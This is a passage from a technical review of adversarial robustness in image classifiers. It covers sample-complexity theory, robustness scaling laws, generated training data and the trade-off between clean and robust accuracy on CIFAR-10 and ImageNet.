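One labelled example is enough to learn this task when there is no attacker. Suppose a classifier uses the entries of one positive example as its weights. For a new positive example, the class average contributes about d to the weighted sum, while the noise contributes about σ²√d, a small fraction of d, so the sign of the sum is almost always right.

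An attacker who can change every entry by ε can shift that sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about εσd, or roughly εd^{5/4}. This is larger than d when ε exceeds about d^{−1/4}. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, and that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. Below about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has a robust error close to 50%, no better than guessing. The number of extra examples needed therefore grows roughly as the square root of d, the number of values in each input. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model robust learning would need about seven times as many examples at the same ε.

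### What the Gaussian model does not prove

The theorem does not show that CIFAR-10 is too small. It assumes that the data form two round clouds of points, which photographs do not. The proof also does not specify its constants, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how many images are needed for CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions.

How much more data robustness requires depends on the data distribution. In the same paper's second model, every entry is either +1 or −1, and each matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One training example is again enough without an attacker, and linear classifiers again need many more to withstand an attack. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 removes the effect of any attack with ε below 1, so it still needs only one example. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding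 layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real image datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did. This is good evidence that the networks and training methods of 2018 needed more data for robustness, but it does not show that every method would. Some of the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 may also have come from robust overfitting, which early stopping reduces without new data.

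### How large a smooth model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on model size instead. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model can amplify a change in its input. For a model f with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each, they showed that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

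up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the part that the inputs can't predict, and η is how far the average squared training error lies below σ². A model needs only about n parameters to fit n labels. If its Lipschitz constant must also stay small, it needs about nd.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property. The chance that a given function of this kind matches n random labels on d-dimensional inputs is therefore at most about e^{−nd/L²}. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

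Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the calculation "highly speculative". Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. In their calculation, they replaced the pixel count with a smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

That estimate assumes 14 million training images. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million, which reduces the estimate to about a tenth. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate of 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 1.3 million images, that gives only about 50 million parameters, fewer than many existing networks have. The law therefore can't be used to decide how large an ImageNet network should be.

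The theorem also concerns l2 changes and training error, whereas the usual benchmark scores measure l-infinity attacks on test images. It shows that a certain model size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. It also doesn't apply if a developer stops training early, before the error falls below the noise level.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to models with several outputs, such as classifiers, and restates the original bound with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 3,072 inputs, and with η and the isoperimetry constant both set to 1, the bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. The proof shows how the requirement grows but guarantees almost nothing about networks of practical size.

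*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) first drops the assumption of isoperimetry, then also the assumption that a model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, while still assuming noise in the labels. With both dropped, the limit for arbitrary bounded data grows only as n^{1/d}, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust accuracy on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two through the gap between robust test error and robust training error. For a model with Lipschitz constant L, clean training error R and an l2 budget ρ, they prove that

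$$\text{gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

A perturbation within the budget can change the model's output by at most Lρ, which limits the robust training error, while no model's test error can fall below σ². If σ² is 0.25, the training error without perturbations is zero and Lρ is 0.1, the test error exceeds the robust training error by at least 0.24. A smooth model that has memorised noisy labels must therefore do worse on new images than on its training images.

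More and colleagues show that the n^{1/d} limit keeps its order across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. When they consider only functions with small error, the limit also depends on the budget and the sample size. Their analysis connects the two ideas but doesn't include the number of parameters, so a developer can't use it to decide how large a network to train.

### Half a million extra photographs

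The first large practical gain came from unlabelled images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved, for the Gaussian model, that the extra examples do not need labels. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples guesses labels for the rest, and enough of the guesses are right for the average to approach θ. Their proof requires 72 times as many examples without labels as with them, but this factor does not grow with d.

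If only a fraction a of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the method needs 1/a times as many relevant examples, and therefore 1/a² times as many unlabelled examples in total. For example, if half the images are irrelevant, it needs four times as many in total.

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea with 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled the pictures with an ordinary classifier, then trained a network on them and CIFAR-10 using a TRADES loss. The network's accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest of several gradient attacks, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and its clean accuracy was nearly 5 points higher. The evaluation predates AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues later found a similar gain.

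Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to test whether extra training images need true labels, because the dataset's 531,000 extra images come with them. Adding these images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels instead raised it by at most one more point.

Both the choice and the number of training images affected robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a network trained with the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues reached 58.4%, and a newly selected set of the same size added 0.7 percentage points. Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.8 points. But the supply of suitable images was limited, because a larger selection contains more images that belong to none of the ten classes.

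### Images from a generator

An image generator can supply as many training images as a developer wants. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared several generators by adding a million images from each to the training of a WideResNet-28-10. Images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points, while images from two older kinds of generator, BigGAN and VDVAE, raised it by 1.6 and 1.1 points. Training on a million diffusion images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones.

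*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) raised the number of generated images to 100 million and reached 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that produces more realistic images. It reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, 4.6 and 8.0 points above the previous best. Under the l2 budget, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 4.4 points to 84.9%.

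| Year | Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Number | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 500,000 | 62.5% (gradient attacks only) |
| 2021 | Generated (*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*) | 1 million | 60.7% (WideResNet-28-10) |
| 2021 | Generated (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*) | 100 million | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Generated (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million | 70.7% |
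| 2024 | Generated (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Generated (Wu and colleagues, vision transformer) | 50 million | 75.0% |

The generators behind the 2021 and 2023 records were trained only on CIFAR-10. Training a generator and then training a classifier on its samples is therefore a single learning method applied to the original 50,000 images. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues would apply to that method too. The rise from 47% to 70.7% therefore shows that CIFAR-10 already contained enough information for much better robustness, and that earlier training methods had failed to use it.

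*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier on images generated by a diffusion model and also trains it to match the diffusion model's internal features. It reports consistent improvements across settings and datasets.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

To measure how these factors trade off, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from seven generator settings. Image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely, ranged from 35.54 for a diffusion model run for only five steps to 1.65 for the best generator. Training sets had 5 to 100 million images, though three of the poorer settings went up to only 30 million. The networks saw nearly every image only once.

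They then fitted a formula for the test loss, measured with the TRADES loss at a weight of 5 under a 40-step PGD attack. With their fitted constants it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. A larger network reduces the first term, and more data reduces the second. Neither affects the third, which only better images can lower, and even perfect images leave it at 0.48.

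For the 316-million-parameter network with 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. A larger network or more images of the same quality can reduce only the first two terms, so more than three-quarters of the loss would remain.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula's main constants to 40 runs with the best generator and its two quality exponents to runs with three others. The formula then predicted the losses well for two generators left out of the fit. One was an easy test, because its FID of 1.76 lies between those of two generators used in the fit. The other required extrapolation, because its FID of 14.26 is more than twice the worst value in the fit.

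The formula fitted poorly at an FID of 35.54. A second formula, in which low-quality extra images stop helping sooner, fitted all seven settings. Both fits left out small networks trained on large sets of good images, which did worse than the curve predicted. Including them barely changed the first formula's constants.

### Dividing a compute budget

Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. Much of the difference comes from the ten attack steps and from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image.

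For a compute budget C, the formula gives the lowest loss when the number of parameters N grows as C^{0.48} and the number of images D grows as C^{0.52}. With ten times the compute, the best allocation therefore has 10^{0.48} ≈ 3.0 times the parameters and 10^{0.52} ≈ 3.3 times the images. For example, it would go from 79 million parameters and 340 million images to about 240 million parameters and 1.1 billion images.

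Poor generated images change how extra compute is divided between parameters and images. When Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to each generator separately, the generator with the worst images gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images. With ten times the compute, the number of parameters would then grow 5.4 times and the number of images only 1.9 times.

According to all the scaling-law fits, the previous record network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on about 3.4 times as many images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the old record. It also used less than a third as much compute per prediction. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

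Their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, processed 500 million training images and reached 73.71%. This run is a useful test of the formula because both its size and its data lie outside the fitted range. The formula gives a loss of about 0.69, which corresponds to roughly 73.6% under PGD and perhaps a point less under AutoAttack. The network beat the AutoAttack estimate by about a point. A difference of this size is not surprising, because the training data also included some real CIFAR-10 images and the published constants are rounded.

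### The plateau near 90%

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the predicted loss is 0.48 and accuracy plateaus at a predicted 89.8%, close to the estimated human accuracy on the attacked images. With the best existing generator, the limit would be only about 84%.

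The height of the plateau is uncertain. The second formula has a limiting loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same line converts to 87%. The line can't hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The networks used to fit it reached accuracies in the low seventies at best, so using it at 90% is a long extrapolation.

Even the existence of a plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Both formulas contain a constant that no amount of compute can remove, but the simpler curve, fitted to the lowest loss at each level of compute, does not. For images with an FID of 1.76, that curve gives a loss of 0.50 at 10^{25} operations, already below the limit of 0.56 for those images under the first formula. The curves separate far beyond the compute that anyone has used, so it's impossible to tell from the runs alone which is right, and the support from the human study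 is therefore important.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human accuracy would take about 10^{30} operations, almost a billion times the compute of their largest run. This would take 25,000 graphics processors from 2024 some 3,000 years. Under the first formula, that much compute would train a model with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

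The curve is almost flat at that point, so lowering the target by one percentage point would cut the estimated compute by a factor of about 300. The exponent of 30 is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that this training method can't reach human accuracy with any realistic amount of compute.

### An earlier curve that fell short

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler curve. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, activation functions, numbers of attack steps and training lengths, with or without a million generated images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%.

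| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network sizes in the fit | 36 to 266 million parameters | 6 to 316 million parameters |
| Generated images | None or 1 million | 5 to 100 million |
| Inputs to the curve | Compute | Parameters, images, FID |
| Best network trained | 60.1% | 73.7% |
| Gain from ten times the compute of the best run | About 1.4 points | About 2.4 points |
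| Upper limit | None | About 90% |

Such a curve can be far off when extrapolated. By the operation count above, the later 73.71% network used about 34 times as much compute as the largest setup that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. Their curve would give about 62% for that much compute. The extra compute went into many more and better images, which their experiments did not include. They had noticed, however, that accuracy grew faster with compute when generated images were available.

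Their training program also fell short of published results. In one setup, they used a network from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which reports 63.58% robust accuracy for it, but they reached only 59.92% and could not find the cause. They did not repeat the runs, so they could not tell how much of the gap was due to chance.

A fitted curve therefore describes one training method with one kind of data. It can be reliable for budgets a few times larger than those it was fitted to, as the 2024 record suggests, but it doesn't limit what other methods can achieve. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, for example, has passed the 2024 record with fewer parameters and fewer distinct images.

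### ImageNet and attacks without a budget

All these constants come from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing vision transformers on ImageNet next, because the exponents and the plateau may not carry over. ImageNet has larger images, which give an attacker more values to change, and 100 times as many classes, and its usual perturbation budget is half as large. Earlier work has found that larger models generally have higher AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet, but that doesn't show how to divide compute between parameters and images.

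In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fitted curves on ImageNet, but for a different kind of robustness. They tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against attacks that used no knowledge of the network and had no perturbation budget. These included coloured geometric masks, noise, blur and changes of artistic style. Ten times the training data lowered the share of successful attacks by 3.2 points on average, and ten times the parameters lowered it by 13.4.

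Almost none of these models were adversarially trained, so the figures don't show how adversarial training scales. An ordinary network that stays accurate under masks and blur can still lose all its accuracy to PGD at 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted each factor separately, but the models with more data tended to be larger, so part of the benefit credited to data may come from size. Their results do agree with the CIFAR-10 work that data quality matters, since some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more.

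### What to spend more on

For a network like the 73.71% one, the first formula predicts that ten times the compute, divided as above, would add about 2.4 points, and another factor of ten about 1.8. Improving the generator enough to halve the FID of its images would add nearly 2 points with the same training compute, almost as much as the first tenfold increase.

At smaller scales, it is better to add generated images before enlarging the network, and to take them from a public diffusion model with a low FID. Once each image appears only a few times in training, network size and data should grow together. If the finished model has to run on little compute, a network half the recommended size can compensate by training on more images, which takes about 10% more training compute.

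## The loss of accuracy on clean images

Extra data and compute have raised both clean and robust accuracy, but adversarially trained networks still misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks. The size of this gap depends heavily on which ordinary network is the baseline.

### How large the loss is

RobustBench lists each robust network's clean accuracy, but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have reached. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 networks on RobustBench's four main rankings with several baselines from ordinary training. Two baselines are the best and the median published accuracy of ordinary classifiers on each dataset. The architecture-matched baseline is the published accuracy of the same network after ordinary training, or of a similar network if nobody has published that figure. The table gives the average gap to each baseline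 in points.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
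| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

(Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption puts every CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy.)

The gap to the best classifier matters to someone choosing between a robust model and the most accurate one available. It overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers also have different architectures. The matched gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points are better estimates of that loss, but about half rely on approximate matches.

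On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy probably looks too small when a robust model is compared with an ordinary model of a different architecture. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16 and instead used that of a WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%. The WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than the WideResNet-70-16, has a baseline of 96.0%, so an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably exceed 95.34%. Under the l2 budget, one robust model appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, though no CIFAR-10 model does so when the architectures match exactly.

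On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to include an error in the other direction. Bunzel puts the top-ranked model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, though it covers only ten models.

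Comparing a robust network with an ordinary baseline doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, even when the two match exactly. Many robust networks train on extra images that the baseline never had, and the ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe that newer ones have surpassed. Both differences make the loss look smaller than it is. Training the same network on the same images, with and without adversarial training, gives a cleaner comparison. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) make this comparison. Both use Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad kinds of animal.

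| Experiment | l-infinity budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 2.6 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 5.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 12.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8% | 83.5% | 10.3 |
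| Yang and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 3.1 |

Each doubling of the perturbation budget slightly more than doubled the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A developer who doesn't need protection at 8/255 can therefore avoid much of this loss by training with a smaller budget.

The loss has shrunk over time. In Bunzel's count, the robust ImageNet models published in 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 average 77.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, 6 points above the average for the whole group. Better data and longer training improve both clean and robust accuracy, so a trade-off between them is visible only when the rest of the training setup stays the same.

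### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss may be inevitable, and proved it for an artificial problem. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak, because its average ηy is small compared with its noise, but together they are very informative. With 10,000 weak features and an η of 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

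Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, so they look exactly as if they came from the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

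With p at 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%. This is because the strong feature is misleading in 50 of every 1,000 examples, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes. It must therefore label at least 40 of those 50 correctly, which requires following the weak features instead of the strong one. After the attack, the weak and strong features conflict in the same way in the other 950 examples. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, but now they are wrong, so it labels at most 190 examples correctly. If it makes some of its ten mistakes on the other 950 clean examples instead, the limit is lower.

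A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data can't remove this limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most informative pixels. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This supports the mechanism, although a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than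 a deep network for photographs.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, also finds that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The data form two Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier on clean data weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, while the most robust one under an l2 attack uses

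$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the budget. The effect of τ is to reduce the influence of features that have little noise but also a small mean, since a small alteration can reverse them.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The best classifier for clean data gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. At an l2 budget of about 0.54, for which τ is 1, the most robust classifier gives the first feature 2.5 times the weight of the second. Its accuracy is 86% on clean data and 69% under attack, while the other classifier's accuracy under attack is less than 1%.

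### Whether image classes are far enough apart

The classes overlap in both of these problems, so some examples could belong to either. Zhang and colleagues showed that clean and robust accuracy can also conflict when the classes don't overlap but lie close together. Their example has a single feature between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between neighbouring stripes of width ε. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attacker with budget ε can always move an example into a stripe with the other label, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

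Yang and colleagues replied that image classes neither overlap nor lie this close together. They measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or 54 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. On SVHN it was 0.094, or 24 levels, after they removed a mislabelled duplicate pair and one very noisy image. Both distances exceed 16 levels, the largest gap that an attacker with a budget of 8 levels could close by changing both images. The classes in MNIST and Restricted ImageNet were also more than twice the attack budget apart. On all four datasets, the distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than those between training images.

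"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" (Yang et al., 2020) proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the set of all possible images in each class, and picks the closest class. A CIFAR-10 picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and, if the measured separation holds generally, at least 54 levels from every other class. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 levels can raise the distance to the cats to at most 8 and lower the other distances to no less than 46, so the label doesn't change.

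The limit proved by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't necessarily hold for datasets like CIFAR-10, because their proof requires overlapping classes and a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the two classes' averages on the weak features. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of clean accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

### What the existence proof leaves open

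The proof doesn't give a way to find such a classifier, because it uses the set of all possible cat images, and a training program has only 5,000 of them. A new cat image may be far from every training image of a dog and still be closer to one of those than to any training image of a cat.

Separation is also a weak condition. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 16 levels in at least one pixel, so apart from near-duplicates, CIFAR-10 would still be separated if its labels were random. A perfectly robust classifier would then exist for the random labels too, but nobody could learn it from examples.

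Robust learning may need many more examples even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for a family of two-class problems. The number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of input values, whereas the number needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on it.

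Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that learning is the obstacle. After adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean training images and 93.5% of the same images under ten-step PGD, so it was large enough to be both accurate and robust on 50,000 images. On test images, clean accuracy was 16.3 points lower, at 83.5%, compared with a gap of 6.2 points for the ordinarily trained network. Accuracy under PGD fell to 43.5%, and robust overfitting probably explains part of that drop.

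They tried to reduce these differences with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With a TRADES weight of 6, dropout raised accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Clean accuracy rose more on SVHN, where dropout took ordinary adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% on clean images and from 54.2% to 57.9% under PGD.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

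Adding altered images to the training set can make a network less accurate on clean ones, even when the altered images are correctly labeled. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) attributes this to the limited amount of training data.

For example, suppose the correct output in a regression problem is the sum of the first and third of three features. The only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and output 1. An altered copy has features (1, 1, 0) and the same correct output. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Without the copy, these are (0, 0, 1). Adding the copy changes them to (½, ½, 1), because nothing in the data shows which of the first two features matters.

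If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because the altered copy led the model to rely on an irrelevant feature that varies a lot, even though the copy was correct and the true rule fits everything perfectly.

Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary model first labels a large set of extra inputs, as in Carmon and colleagues' method. The robust model must then fit the altered copies while staying as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on those inputs. In the example, this gives weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 1) and an error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, but this doesn't guarantee the same for deep networks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version that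 used only the labelled CIFAR-10 images had at most 85.5% clean accuracy, about 8 points below ordinary training.

The finite-data explanation can be true despite an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues that seems to conflict with it. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used very few MNIST images, and lowered it only as they added more. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical model from 2020 in which, for small perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks, and disappears in the limit of infinite data.

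CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern fairly well. As training sets grew, the clean accuracy of leading robust networks at 8/255 rose from 87.3% in 2017 to 95.8% for the 2025 vision transformer, though better architectures and longer training contributed too. If the highest achievable clean accuracy is 99.5%, any unavoidable loss at the transformer's 75% robust accuracy is at most 3.7 points. The unavoidable loss could be larger at higher levels of robustness.

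### Whether the training objective is wrong

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blamed the loss on the objective that adversarial training minimises. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for image x, and q(y|x) the network's. The usual robust error is

$$R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

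where x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x. This asks the network to give the altered image the label probabilities of the original. Suppose the original is a cat with probability 0.9, and an alteration makes it blurry enough to lower the true probability to 0.7. A network that answers 0.7 for the altered image is exactly right but still pays a penalty. Even the true probabilities don't minimise R, so training pushes the network towards answers that change too little.

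Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the network with the truth at the same point:

$$R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The true probabilities now give an error of zero. Nobody knows them for real images, however, so a training program can't minimise this error directly. Pang and colleagues got around the problem by replacing the KL divergence with a proper distance between probabilities, for which they proved that

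$$|R-C|\ \le\ R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}\ \le\ R+C$$

Here C measures how much the true probabilities can change within the budget. Lowering R lowers an upper limit on SCORE, but once R falls below C, the left-hand side grows again and the network becomes smoother than the true probabilities. In an artificial problem where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when R fell to about the same value. This rise looks much like overfitting.

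The explanation holds only if altering an image within the budget changes its true label probabilities. If CIFAR-10 classes are as clearly separated as Yang and colleagues believe, C is close to zero, the two errors are nearly equal, and the usual definition can't cause a 10-point loss. Pang and colleagues can't compute C for real datasets, but they expect it to be larger for more complex ones.

In practice, their method replaces the KL divergence in existing loss functions with a squared error. They report that this improved the best methods of the time under AutoAttack. But squared error also puts less weight on images that the network gets badly wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that the usual definition caused the loss of accuracy.

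### What the TRADES weight buys

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by adjusting the weight that TRADES puts on stable predictions. Yang and colleagues trained networks at three weights, and tested them with ten-step PGD:

| TRADES weight | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
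| 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the loss of clean accuracy had occurred by a weight of 1. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Lowering the weight would therefore have been a poor way to recover clean accuracy.

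On Restricted ImageNet, by contrast, clean accuracy fell steadily, and the step from 3 to 6 lowered it by 1.8 points without raising accuracy under attack. The network's outputs became about twice as stable against small changes to the image, but the extra stability no longer prevented errors.

Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 runs had shown a steeper trade-off, with clean accuracy falling by more than 5 points as the weight rose from 1 to 5. The trade-off therefore varies with the network and training schedule as well as the dataset. A developer can measure it by training at three or four weights and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is best measured with AutoAttack, because low TRADES weights sometimes mask gradients.

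### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach combines the predictions of two networks. *MixedNUTS* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, needs no further training. It averages the class probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one, after applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores. A grid search sets the function's three settings and the mixing weight.

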